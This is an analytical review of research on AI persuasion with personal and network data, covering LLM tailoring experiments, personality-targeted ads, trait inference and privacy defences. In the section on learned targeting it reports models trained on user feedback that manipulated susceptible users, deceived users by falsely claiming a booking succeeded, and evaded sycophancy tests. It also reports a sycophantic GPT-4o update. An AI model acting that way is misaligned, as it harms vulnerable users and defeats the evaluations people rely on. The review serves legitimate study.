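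Averaged over all three methods, personal data added 0.43 points of opinion change, with a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without the data moved opinions by 8.5 points, so adding it made them about 5% more effective, a smaller gain than other changes produced.

| Change | Additional effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.43 |
| Adding a reward model to commercial models | 0.63 |
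| Using ten times the computing power to train the model (estimated) | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.32 |
| Replacing one version of GPT-4o with a later one | 3.50 |

The last change comes from post-training, in which a developer adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be about the same size. But post-training doesn't always have such a large effect. For commercial models, adding a reward model helped only slightly more than personal data did.

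Information density, the number of checkable claims a model made in a conversation, explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects across all the conditions. Each additional claim went with a gain of about 0.30 points, so personal data added about as much as one or two more claims. The claims didn't have to be true, and when the later version of GPT-4o concentrated on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, down from 78%.

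The reward model used other people's data in another way, learning from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies tend to change minds. An operator could do the same with its users' conversations, making its assistant more persuasive without any information about the person it is talking to.

The 0.43-point gain probably understates how much knowing about a person helps persuasion, because the models in the comparison group also learned about participants during the conversation. If a participant objected to the cost of a policy, the model could address cost whether or not it had their survey answers. The experiment measures how much a profile adds to a conversation, which is the relevant question for an assistant. Even a small gain might interest an operator that already has the data and can use it at almost no extra cost.

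### Personality, advertisements and donations

Studies of tailoring to personality have had more favourable results. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues conclude from seven experiments with 1,788 people that personalised messages written by ChatGPT are significantly more influential than non-personalised ones.

But their first two experiments, which used an earlier model, GPT-3, included no general message. The model wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for opposite personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. Participants rated on a scale which advertisement in each pair was more effective, and filled in a personality questionnaire. In the larger experiment, with 471 people, someone one standard deviation more extraverted than average leaned towards the extravert's advertisement by 0.29 standard deviations. The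 figures were 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness.

These results show that GPT-3 could write advertisements that appealed to different people, but not that an introvert would prefer an advertisement written for introverts to a good one written for everybody. In Hackenburg and Margetts's terms, the results compare messages tailored to true facts about the reader with messages tailored to false ones.

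*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) also didn't compare tailored messages with a general one. In the first study, 400 people saw advertisements tailored to openness or neuroticism, and chose those written by a language model over those written by human experts 51.1% of the time. In the second, 800 people saw advertisements based on general principles such as authority and scarcity, and preferred the model's 59.1% of the time. Both studies compared the model with human experts, rather than tailored advertisements with general ones, and the second also used images, so the results don't show that the model was better at general persuasion than at tailoring.

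*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) is the best recent test of behaviour. Americans saw six short posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. The posts, written by people or GPT-4.5, were general, tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, or tailored to someone with different characteristics.

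In the first study, with 658 participants, tailored posts raised no more money than general ones, and posts tailored to the wrong person raised less. In the second, with 642 participants, tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for general posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. The gain over general posts was statistically significant and came to about a quarter of a cent per post, or 23% more than a general post raised.

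The second study reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first but replaced the human-written ones. The new writers were members of the public who wrote tailored posts for people like themselves and could win a prize if their posts raised the most money. Since GPT-4.5's posts didn't change, its tailoring can't have improved between the studies. The different result could come from the new human writers or from chance. The researchers found no significant difference between human and GPT-4.5 posts in how much tailoring helped.

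Another 2026 experiment shows that personal data don't guarantee persuasion. Dalmiere and colleagues had 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues. The language models' texts were all personalised, but GPT-4's changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. Additional training on persuasive arguments made a smaller model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. The experiment included no persuasive texts without personalisation, so it can't show whether personalisation made GPT-4's texts more or less persuasive.

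### Why do the results differ?

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 groups, and Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to detect differences of at least two points. Judging by the precision of the largest experiments, a study would need roughly 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points.

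Salvi and colleagues' corrected result is compatible with that gain of 0.43 points. On their scale, it would raise the odds by about 5% at most, which is well inside their interval. Small studies can easily miss an effect of this size, and those that find a significant effect are likely to exaggerate it.

Of the other possible causes, these experiments cleanly isolate only the choice of comparison message. Hackenburg and Margetts tested correctly tailored, general and wrongly tailored messages in the same experiment, as did Caffier and colleagues. In both of Caffier and colleagues' studies, tailored posts raised more than wrongly tailored ones, but they raised more than general posts in only one. A study that compares tailored messages only with wrongly tailored ones can therefore find an effect that a comparison with general messages would not.

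A weak general message leaves more room for tailoring to help. This could explain Salvi and colleagues' large estimate of tailoring's effect, since they told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. In every group except the one that faced GPT-4 with access to personal data, participants tended to move further towards the side they had been assigned to argue.

Hackenburg and Margetts's results seem to fit this explanation, because tailoring did worst on China, where the general message was strongest. But that pattern could partly be an artefact, since any chance result that made the general message look better on one issue would also make tailoring look worse by comparison.

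The larger experiments are a better test of the explanation, and they don't support it. Hackenburg and colleagues report that personal data produced a gain of 0.06 points for the mostly weaker open models in their first study and 0.77 points for the commercial models, without a reward model, in their third. The difference could be chance, but it is in the opposite direction from what the explanation predicts.

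A conversational format is not enough to produce a large gain from tailoring. In the large British experiments, talking to GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.94 points more than reading a 200-word message it had written, but personal data added less than half a point to the effect of conversation. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested that personalisation might help more in a conversation than in a single message. Whether it helps even slightly more is still open, because the experiments that tailored single messages differed in too many other ways for a clear comparison.

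Psychologists and political scientists disagree about which traits matter. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts respond to the objection that they used simple demographic facts instead of richer psychological ones. They argue that age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes, and that campaigns can get these data. They also point out that they measured attitude change directly, unlike several personality studies, including those by Matz and colleagues and by Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, 2024).

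The large British experiments tested a third kind of information, people's own reasons for their views, which should be especially useful for crafting a reply. Weighting the published estimates by precision gives an average gain of about 0.36 points when the model received only the initial rating and reasons. The gain was about 0.67 points when a reward model also had the demographic and political details. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the reward model could also explain it.

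The effect of tailoring to personality remains the hardest to judge. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) found in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* that political advertisements tailored to personality were still more persuasive than non-targeted ones when a pop-up warned people about the targeting. But studies of personality tend to use different topics, comparisons and measures from studies of demographics, so a difference in their results could come from the study design or the type of trait. To separate the two, researchers would have to give one model personality scores for some people and demographic facts for others, and compare both with the same general message.

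A chatbot could also tailor its arguments to live signals from the body. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), Wei, Qu and colleagues had 24 people argue with a chatbot while wearing a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupils. When the chatbot received these data, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards its position on a seven-point scale than they did with a comparison chatbot (95% interval 0.06 to 1.07). But the chatbot with the data was also instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone, and the comparison chatbot was not. In a preliminary test, judges rarely noticed adaptation to emotion when the chatbot had only the data or only the instructions, but almost always did when it had both. This suggests that the data affected its replies, but the persuasion experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the instructions.

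Researchers also measure persuasion in different ways. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models (2025)* covers only seven studies, whose measures include changes in attitude, intentions, compliance and people's own ratings of how effective a message was. If ratings exaggerated the benefits of tailoring, that could explain the favourable results for advertisements.

The two experiments that measured more than one outcome had mixed results. In Caffier and colleagues' second study, participants rated GPT-4.5's tailored and general posts as almost equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7), even though the tailored posts raised more money overall. In the headset experiment, giving the chatbot access to participants' body signals raised ratings of its persuasiveness by 1.42 points before participants knew about the access, but by only 0.33 afterwards. There was no clear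 sign that the effect on opinions also shrank. Ratings can therefore miss an effect or exaggerate one, and they can't settle whether tailoring changes what people do.

All these experiments used models that are now at least a generation old. Newer models may use personal data better, but they may also write stronger general messages, so the value of that data could rise or fall. The largest experiments show no clear trend either way. Their eleven estimates of the effect, for models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, lie between −0.20 and +0.94 points.

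## How much persuasion survives when the trait is only guessed?

An operator that guesses people's traits, instead of asking about them as some researchers do, will get some wrong and send those people messages written for someone else. Those messages may persuade them less than a general one would, so tailoring to guessed traits can work worse than not tailoring at all.

### The break-even accuracy

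Let q be the chance that the guess is right. Let a be how much more a matching message changes opinions than a general one does, and b how much less a mismatched message does. If the operator tailors its message for everyone, a share q of people gain a and the rest lose b, so on average

gain over a general message = qa − (1 − q)b

The gain is zero when q equals b/(a + b), the break-even accuracy. Below that, the operator would do better to send everyone the general message.

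If a and b are both 2 percentage points, for example, the break-even accuracy is 50% and the gain is 4q − 2 points. Two points is a generous value for a, because in the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, no method of using personal data added more than one point in any study. The table applies the gain formula to accuracies that Zheleva and Getoor reported for Facebook and Flickr.

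| Trait and method | Accuracy | Share who get a tailored message | Average gain across all users, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics, guessing the commonest view | 56.5% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Politics, friends (LINK) | 58.1% | 100% | 0.32 |
| Country, guessing the commonest | 27.7% | 100% | −0.89 |
| Country, friends (LINK) | 56.5% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Country, all groups | 63.5% | 100% | 0.54 |
| Country, selected groups | 83.6% | 51% | 0.69 |
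| Any trait, known for certain | 100% | 100% | 2.00 |

These are illustrations from data published in 2009, not forecasts for an assistant.

For politics, using friends' data adds at most about 0.06 points. This is the improvement in accuracy over guessing the most common view, 1.6 percentage points, multiplied by a + b. Guessing the most common view means sending every student a message written for liberals, which takes no data about any individual. The improvement in accuracy was not statistically significant, so the true gain could be zero. If detecting a gain of 0.43 points takes roughly 20,000 people in each group, detecting a gain of 0.06 points would take close to a million.

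LINK's accuracy for country on Flickr happens to equal the baseline for politics on Facebook, so the gain is also 0.26 points. Here, though, the entire gain comes from network data. Without it, an operator that treated everyone as American would lose 0.89 points, so it would send the general message and gain nothing.

Tailoring messages with only selected groups works best, even though those groups cover only half of the users. The covered users gain 1.34 points each, and the rest get the general message and lose nothing. The average gain across all users is 0.69 points, compared with 0.54 from using every group to tailor a message for everybody. An operator can therefore do better by not guessing for some users, as long as a wrong guess makes a message less persuasive.

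The harm from a wrong guess varies greatly between experiments. In the second charity study by Caffier and colleagues, matching posts raised 2.6 percentage points more of the bonus than general ones, and mismatched posts raised 0.1 points less than general ones. Tailoring would then beat general posts if guesses were right more than about 4% of the time, and guesses that were right 58% of the time would keep more than half of the benefit. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, messages tailored to false facts did about 3.1 points worse than general ones. Messages tailored to true facts also did slightly worse, so on those estimates no level of accuracy would make tailoring better than a general message. If the true benefit of a match were 0.43 points and a mismatch did 3.1 points of harm, the operator would need to be right 88% of the time to break even.

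The formula also treats all mismatches as equally harmful, although a message written for liberals may put off a conservative more than a moderate. It also assumes that people whose traits are easy to guess are as persuadable as everyone else. If committed partisans are the easiest to identify and the hardest to persuade, as they may be, the gain would be smaller than the accuracy of the guesses suggests.

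An operator with a separate probability for each person could tailor messages only for people above the break-even point, but this requires accurate probabilities. If a match gains 2 points and a mismatch loses 6, the break-even point is 75%. For the earlier target with 50 friends, treating the friends as independent gave a probability of 98%, when 67% was more realistic. The operator would expect to gain 1.84 points by tailoring for this person, but at 67% it would lose 0.64 points on average.

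### Advertisements matched to a guessed personality

A few studies have guessed a trait, tailored a message to it and measured the response. The largest, *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), reached about 3.7 million people through three Facebook campaigns. Facebook did not let advertisers target people by personality, but it did let them target people by their likes. The researchers used likes and test results from the myPersonality app to calculate the average personality of the people who liked each page, then targeted fans of the pages with the most extreme averages. Fans of "Stargate", for example, counted as introverts, and fans of "Making People Laugh" as extraverts.

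This is inference from similar users in its simplest form, with only one like to go on for each person.

The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women, with some ads written for extraverts and others for introverts. The second advertised a crossword app, with ads written for people high or low in openness, the preference for novelty over convention. Each audience saw both kinds of ad. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

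| Audience | Purchases or installs per 100,000 people: matching ad | Mismatched ad |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (beauty retailer) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (beauty retailer) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (crossword app) | 956 | 415 |
| High openness (crossword app) | 478 | 537 |

Women who saw a matching ad were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one, but no more likely to click. People who saw a matching ad for the crossword app were 1.31 times as likely to install it.

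Neither campaign included a general ad, so these ratios combine the benefit of a match with the cost of a mismatch. As a rough substitute, we can use the counts to estimate what would have happened if everyone had seen the better of the two ads. For the crossword app, the ad written for people low in openness did at least as well in both audiences, so tailoring would have gained nothing. For the beauty retailer, showing the introverts' ad to two audiences of equal size would have led to about 13.6 purchases per 100,000 people, compared with 15.1 with matching ads. That makes the gain from matching 11% rather than 54%, and it depends on a difference between the ads among extraverts that isn't statistically significant. Choosing the better ad after seeing the results somewhat overstates its performance, but an advertiser could identify it with a small trial.

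The third campaign did compare a tailored ad with a standard one. It promoted a puzzle game to fans of similar games, who were somewhat introverted on average according to the myPersonality data. The company's usual ad promised "intense action", while the new one suggested winding down with a puzzle after a hard day. The new ad led to 374 installs per 100,000 people and the old one to 324, an increase of about 15%. However, the old ad was hardly neutral, since its tone might have suited extraverts better. The new one might also have appealed more to everyone. Matz and colleagues report evidence that this doesn't explain the whole effect, but the main experiment had no extraverted audience for comparison.

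Guessing from a single like probably weakened the effects. Suppose the likes place people on the correct side of a two-way trait with probability q. A matching ad gains qa − (1 − q)b and a mismatched ad gains (1 − q)a − qb, so the measured difference is

(2q − 1)(a + b)

If the guess is right 60% of the time, the study would measure only a fifth of the difference it would find if every guess were right. Matz and colleagues therefore call their estimates conservative.

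### Did the ads reach comparable people?

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. The researchers running the ads chose the audiences, but Facebook's algorithms determined which members of each audience saw which ad. If the introverts who saw the ads written for introverts were already more likely to buy than those who saw the other ads, the matching ads would sell more even if the wording made no difference.

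Facebook's system could plausibly have produced such a pattern. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) explains that the system holds an auction each time a user could see an ad. An ad's chance of winning depends on the advertiser's bid and on a prediction of how that user will respond to the ad. The system can therefore show two ads to different people even when both have the same target audience.

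Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimisation was highly unlikely to explain their results, and they called for A/B tests to settle the matter. Their original paper had reported that the effects held after controlling for age and, in the crossword campaign, gender. But groups with the same ages and genders can still differ in how much they shop.

The problem remains in an ordinary A/B test on Facebook. The test randomly assigns which users are eligible for each ad, but the delivery algorithm selects which of them see it. Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, checked 181,890 such tests run by advertisers in 2025. They compared the audiences on basic characteristics and on the vector of 72 numbers that Meta uses to rank ads for each user. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation.

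The imbalance disappeared when both campaigns had identical settings and the advertiser had fixed where the ads would appear. Only three tests in the sample met those conditions, but seventeen more from a longer period also showed no imbalance. A clean test of tailoring on Facebook therefore looks possible, though few advertisers run one. These data are from 2025, so they can't show how unbalanced the earlier campaigns were.

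Burtch and colleagues point out that advertisers may not mind, because they want to know how an ad will perform with the system's help. An advertiser that sells more with personality-matched ads gains whether the wording or the choice of readers caused the increase. But the difference matters to someone asking whether a tailored argument changes minds.

### Personality guessed from a few lines of text

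Researchers avoid the delivery problem by assigning messages at random. Zarouali, Dobber and colleagues (2022) did this in *Using a personality-profiling algorithm to investigate political microtargeting*. Participants wrote a message on a mock social media site, and an algorithm used their words to estimate how extraverted they were. They then saw a political ad that matched or didn't match the estimate.

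*Micro-targeting can influence voting choice, UvA research project shows* (DutchNews, 2020) describes one version, in which the ad was for the VVD, a right-wing Dutch party. The ads for extraverts said the country was safer than ever, and the ads for introverts said its security was at risk. Across two experiments, ads were more persuasive when they matched the person's trait. Dobber thought such ads might give a wavering voter a final push but would not win over a committed supporter of a party on the other side.

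A later experiment, *Personality and susceptibility to political microtargeting* (Zarouali, Dobber and Schreuder, 2024), compared guessed and reported traits directly. In it, 280 people reported whether they relied more on thinking or feeling, and an algorithm estimated the same trait. Participants then saw either a rational or an emotional ad for a political party. Ads that matched people's own answers improved their attitudes to the party and their intentions to vote for it, but the researchers found no significant effect when ads matched the algorithm's estimates.

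Inaccurate guesses would produce that result, but it doesn't prove that the effect was gone. If the algorithm were right 65% of the time, the measured difference would be 30% of the difference based on true traits. Detecting it would take about 11 times as many people, or more than 3,000 if 280 had been just enough with true traits.

In both papers, the algorithm guessed the trait from the participant's own writing, so neither tests guesses based on friends or on strangers' behaviour. Both also compare matching ads only with mismatched ones, not with a general ad.

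### Learning who responds without naming a trait

An operator may not need to guess a trait. Suppose a bank has two arguments for a savings account, one about security and one about growth, and a record of how earlier customers responded to each. Among customers whose vectors resemble a new customer's, the security argument raised sign-ups by three percentage points and the growth argument by one. The bank can send the new customer the security argument without anyone knowing whether the vector reflects age, anxiety or having children.

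Persuasion then depends on how well the system predicts the effect of each message, not on the accuracy of a trait label. This could work better than tailoring to a label such as "introvert", which covers people who respond quite differently. But the system has to learn small differences in response from noisy data, and dividing users into finer groups leaves fewer people in each. Even the beauty campaign, which reached more than three million people, led to only 390 purchases.

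The system can also learn to target people who would buy without the ad. Suppose that 10% of one group would buy a product without seeing an ad and 12% after seeing it, while in another group the ad raises the figure from 2% to 6%. A system that looks only for buyers will show the ad to the first group, although the ad has twice the effect on the second. To learn whose behavior an ad changes, the operator has to withhold it from some people at random. Meta offers advertisers tests that do this, called Lift tests. Burtch and colleagues checked 3,204 of them and found that the people eligible for the ads closely matched those who were not.

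Meta's ad system already uses a vector of numbers for each user to predict whether that person will click or buy, without needing a named trait. Advertisers don't need to know why the person is likely to respond. According to Burtch and colleagues, the vector's 72 numbers encode most of what Meta knows about the user that is relevant to ad targeting, including pages liked and past clicks.

Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model did something similar in conversation, scoring each possible reply using only the dialogue so far. It raised a small open model's effect on opinions from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as an early version of GPT-4o. However, the reward model also increased the number of checkable claims that open models made, which suggests that much of the gain may have come from choosing replies that would persuade anyone, rather than replies suited to the particular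 person.

### Models that learn to single out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give a clearer example of learned targeting, although with simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that its developer had trained to behave safely, talk to users played by another language model. After each round of conversations, they trained Llama to give more replies like those that got a thumbs-up and fewer like those that got a thumbs-down.

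In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drug use. Most users rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement to give in. The text about these users hinted that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of the population, the trained model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The wording of the hints mattered little, and the result held even when the text did not describe these users as gullible.

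Training on earlier users' reactions had led the model to treat a new user like earlier ones who had given similar cues, without looking up anyone else's record during the conversation. Other people's data can therefore shape what an assistant says to someone even if the operator has deleted those people's conversations.

With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so these tests did not reveal the problem. Adding examples of safe behaviour did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it could also change the form of the manipulation. When a booking tool kept failing, a model trained without this filter learned to lie that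 the booking had succeeded, while one trained with it learned to talk users out of booking.

The experiment has two main limits as evidence about persuasion. First, Williams and colleagues decided which users would reward bad advice and put clues to this in the text, whereas susceptible people in real life may be much harder to recognise. Second, a thumbs-up measures approval, not a change of mind. The researchers came closest to measuring persuasion in a setting where users were undecided about something harmful, such as whether to start smoking. Training greatly increased the share who went ahead, but the researchers had made the harmful choice rewarding for every simulated user in that setting, which they acknowledged was unrealistic.

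OpenAI has since had a related problem with real users, and in April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The episode supports the concern about training on users' approval. It isn't evidence of targeting, because OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour, not one limited to susceptible people.

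### A friend as evidence and a friend as endorser

Friends can also affect persuasion without revealing anything about the user. Suppose Ben likes a brand of coffee and his friend Ana has never mentioned coffee. A company could take Ben's taste as evidence about Ana's and show her an ordinary coffee ad, and she couldn't tell that Ben had played a part. Or it could add a line to the ad saying that Ben likes the brand. The company would then be using Ben's name to influence her, which might work even if the two have quite different tastes.

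Bakshy and colleagues (2012), in *Social Influence in Social Advertising*, separated these two effects in field experiments on Facebook. People whose friends like a brand are more likely to respond to its ads, but this could be because they resemble their friends. So the researchers varied only what the ad said, changing the number of friends' names shown in one experiment and adding or leaving out a small line naming a friend in the other. Because the versions were assigned at random, any difference in response had to come from the names and not from what the friendships revealed about the user. The names increased responses, and the effect was strongest for close friends.

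The break-even formula doesn't apply to such a line, because the company has no trait to guess. The equivalent for an assistant would be to tell a user that a particular friend had found an argument convincing. Unlike silently using a friend's data to choose the argument, this would reveal something about the friend and let the user see what the assistant was doing.

### Why similar friends need not have influenced each other

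Without an experiment, the two effects are very hard to tell apart. People can often buy something soon after their friends do even when friends have no influence on each other, and an operator who notices this pattern might wrongly conclude that friends persuade each other. Suppose half of all people are keen hikers, and 80% of each person's friends belong to the same group as that person. Each month, 20% of hikers and 2% of other people buy walking boots, regardless of what their friends buy.

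If a friend bought boots last month, there is a 91% chance that the friend is a hiker and so a 75% chance that the user is one too. The user then has about a 15% chance of buying boots this month, compared with about 10% if the friend didn't buy any. The user is nearly 50% more likely to buy boots after the friend does, but only because the friend's purchase is evidence that the user probably hikes.

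*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) showed how general the problem is. In the example, hiking affects both what people buy and whom they befriend. Looking only at pairs of friends, an analyst will therefore find that their hobbies are correlated, and so their purchases are too. The analyst could remove this correlation by comparing hikers only with other hikers, but that requires knowing who hikes. Controlling for the user's own past purchases is not enough, because many hikers haven't bought boots recently.

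Looking at the direction of the friendship doesn't help much either. Shalizi and Thomas found that homophily on a hidden trait could produce lopsided patterns in friends' behaviour without any influence. If Ana names Ben as a friend and Ben doesn't name Ana, a lopsided pattern between them is therefore weak evidence that Ben influences Ana more than she influences him. Shalizi and Thomas also demonstrated the opposite error. When people copy their friends in a network with homophily, a choice can become correlated with a trait that has nothing to do with it. A brand of phone might become common among members of one party only because they have more friends in that party to copy.

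The reason two contacts are alike makes little difference for prediction. An operator can guess from Ben's boots that Ana may want some, whether she copies him or shares his hobby. The reason does matter when the operator tries to use Ben to influence Ana. If they merely share a hobby, persuading Ben to buy boots won't lead Ana to buy them, and neither will telling her that he has. Likewise, six contacts who support one party may be good evidence of a user's vote even if none of them could change it.

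## What limits the use of other people's data?

Someone who refuses to sync contacts with an assistant keeps their own address book private, but friends can still upload address books that contain that person's number. In *unFriendly*, Thomas, Grier and Nicol studied the same problem on Facebook, where friends' public lists can expose a private friend list. Using more than 80,000 profiles, they predicted traits such as politics and religion from friendships and messages exposed by other people's looser privacy settings. Accuracy reached 84% for the easiest of the eight traits they tried.

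They propose showing a shared item only to people whom everyone mentioned in it would allow. If Alice shows her friend list only to her friends and Bob shows his to everyone, only Alice's friends can see that she and Bob are friends. The audience shrinks as more people are involved, and a large group photo may be visible to nobody. The rule also restricts only what other users see, because Facebook would still have to know about the friendship to apply it.

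When traits are inferred from similar users, there is nobody to negotiate with, because one user's withdrawal barely changes what a page reveals about everyone else who likes it. For example, if 40 of the 50 people who like a page and disclose their politics support one party, and one of those 40 deletes their account, the share falls from 80% to 79.6%.

### Hiding links and likes

Lindamood, Heatherly and colleagues (2009), in *Inferring Private Information Using Social Network Data*, measured how well hiding information protects against such inferences. They used data from about 35,000 Facebook users around Dallas who called themselves liberal or conservative, removed the most revealing information, and tried to predict the politics of half the users from the other half.

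| Information removed | Accuracy from links | From profile details | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 79.4% | 79.7% |
| Each user's ten most telling links | 58.6% | 79.4% | 78.0% |
| The ten most telling details in the network | 69.8% | 70.0% | 71.8% |
| Both | 60.7% | 70.0% | 70.7% |

Hiding links badly weakened the attack that used only links, but hardly affected the one that also used profile details. Lindamood and colleagues found that removing both links and profile details worked best, but thought this would probably make a social network too hard to use. *Attack Tolerance of Link Prediction Algorithms* (2018) warns that attackers may also be able to use software that predicts missing links to find hidden friends, and so infer people's traits more effectively.

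People can hide Likes more easily. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016) repeated Kosinski and colleagues' predictions. They then counted how many Facebook Likes a person would have to hide to drop out of the 10% of users with the highest score for a trait. The average was about seven, or 2% to 3% of the person's Likes. People who actually had the trait usually needed to hide more. Gay men in the top 10% had to hide 11 Likes on average, compared with three for straight men whom the model had wrongly placed there.

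A company could make it much harder for users to block an inference by hiding Likes if it changed its model. With naive Bayes, which was slightly less accurate, the average number of Likes a user had to hide rose to about 50, because that method counts related Likes as separate evidence and many remain after a few are hidden. Success is also measured relative to other users, as leaving the top tenth of predicted scores, so a tenth of users would still be in that group even if everyone hid their most telling Likes.

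### Adding misleading behaviour

Another approach is to add false clues. Weinsberg and colleagues paired their gender classifier with a defence, BlurMe, which adds ratings for films more typical of the other gender. The strongest version always picks the films to which a classifier gives the most weight. *BlurM(or)e* (Strucks, Slokom and Larson, 2019) reports that adding 10% more ratings this way cut the classifier's accuracy from 80.2% to 2.5%.

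This protects users less than it appears to, because with only two possible answers, an attacker who knows about the defence can reverse each one and be right 97.5% of the time. The defence is also easy to spot, because most of the false ratings go to the same few films. The film *Persuasion*, for example, ended up with about ten times its original number of ratings.

Strucks and colleagues therefore stopped adding ratings to a film once its total had doubled, and removed some ratings from the most active users. In their tests, this reduced the classifier's accuracy from 76% to 19%. The change is harder to notice, but an attacker who found out could still reverse the answers and be right 81% of the time. The results also depended on the scale of the ratings. When the researchers rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, the original defence reduced accuracy only from 81% to 70%. Guessing "man" every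 time would be about as accurate, so this may protect users better than an accuracy of 2.5%, which an attacker could reverse.

Jia and Gong (2018), in *AttriGuard*, make the false clues unpredictable. Their software runs on the user's side and doesn't need to know the true trait, which BlurMe does. To hide a user's city, it works in two steps:

1. For each possible city, it finds a small set of changes to the user's app ratings that would make a classifier predict that city.
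2. It picks a city at random and makes the changes for it. Common cities are more likely to come up, and cities that would require many changes are less likely.

Without the defence, most of the attacks Jia and Gong tested correctly identified the city for about 40% of users, compared with 10% from guessing the most common of the 25 cities. Changing no more than four ratings per user on average cut the accuracy of several attacks by 75%, to about the level of guessing. But users had rated only 23 apps on average, so four changes affect about a sixth of a typical record. An attack that first tried to filter out the noise lost accuracy more slowly, and Jia and Gong left open whether a better filter could defeat the defence. They also didn't test attackers who could see the user's friends.

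Later work has looked for changes that harm recommendations less. In *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (2024), the method that hid users' gender best included removing items from their histories, and it made recommendations only slightly worse.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy adds random noise to results computed from a database to limit how much they depend on any one record. In the definition Beigi and Liu give, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A smaller ε means more noise and stronger protection.

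Suppose an operator wants to count how many of a user's eight contacts support a party, while protecting each contact's answer. One contact can change the count by one, so a standard method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε, where a smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1, a true count of six typically becomes a number between five and seven, and the operator can still guess the user's politics. With ε = 0.1, the average error is ten contacts, so the count is useless. *Personalized Social Recommendations* (2011) similarly found that recommendations based only on a user's social links could be both good and private only for a small subset of users, or under lenient privacy settings.

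For larger networks, *GAP* (2022) describes a graph neural network that adds noise each time it combines information from a person's friends. In one test, the model predicted which of six class years each student in a Facebook network belonged to.

| What the method protects | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% |
| Each friendship (ε = 4) | 76.3% |
| Each person's whole record (ε = 8) | 63.2% |
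| All friendships, by not using them | 50.8% |

Friendships still raised accuracy by more than 12 percentage points when whole records were protected. The protection worked as designed, since an attack that tried to detect whose records were in the training data did little better than chance. But hiding whether one student's record was used doesn't stop the model from learning that friends tend to be in the same year.

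Beigi and Liu also warn that the guarantee is weaker when records depend on each other, as friends' records do. *Safeguarding Graph Neural Networks against Topology Inference Attacks* (2025) found that protecting individual links doesn't adequately protect a network's overall structure.

*GAP* relies on the operator to add the noise. *Towards Personalized Differentially Private Learning for Decentralized Local Graphs* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each user's device adds the noise before sending anything. On a network of scientific papers, this noise reduced the accuracy of a majority vote among neighbours from over 90% to near random guessing. However, the operator still sees every link. In a test on the music site LastFM, the same system could still predict which of 18 countries was a user's home, with 81% accuracy at ε = 1. He and colleagues count this as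 a success because they aim to keep the data useful while hiding which artists each person likes, but it would not satisfy a user who wanted to hide their country.

Whether these defences restrain an operator depends on what data it receives. Hiding a friend list or altering published ratings can mislead outsiders, but the operator still has the originals. False ratings could mislead the operator only if it never saw the true ones. That is hard to arrange with an assistant, because users have to describe their real problems to get useful advice, and their friends' data come from the friends, not the user.

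### European law

Legal rules can bind an operator that holds the original data. The main European rules differ in whether they cover an assistant's ordinary answers as well as its ads. The table describes these rules as first adopted, but the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR and the AI Act in November 2025, so some details may have changed.

| EU rule | What it restricts | Ads | Ordinary answers |
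|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Using data that reveal sensitive traits, without explicit consent or another exception | Yes | Yes |
| Digital Services Act | Ads based on profiling with sensitive data | Yes, on online platforms | No |
| Political advertising regulation (2024/900) | Using personal data to target political ads online | Political ads only | Rarely |
| AI Act | Certain manipulative or exploitative AI systems that are likely to cause significant harm | Yes | Yes |

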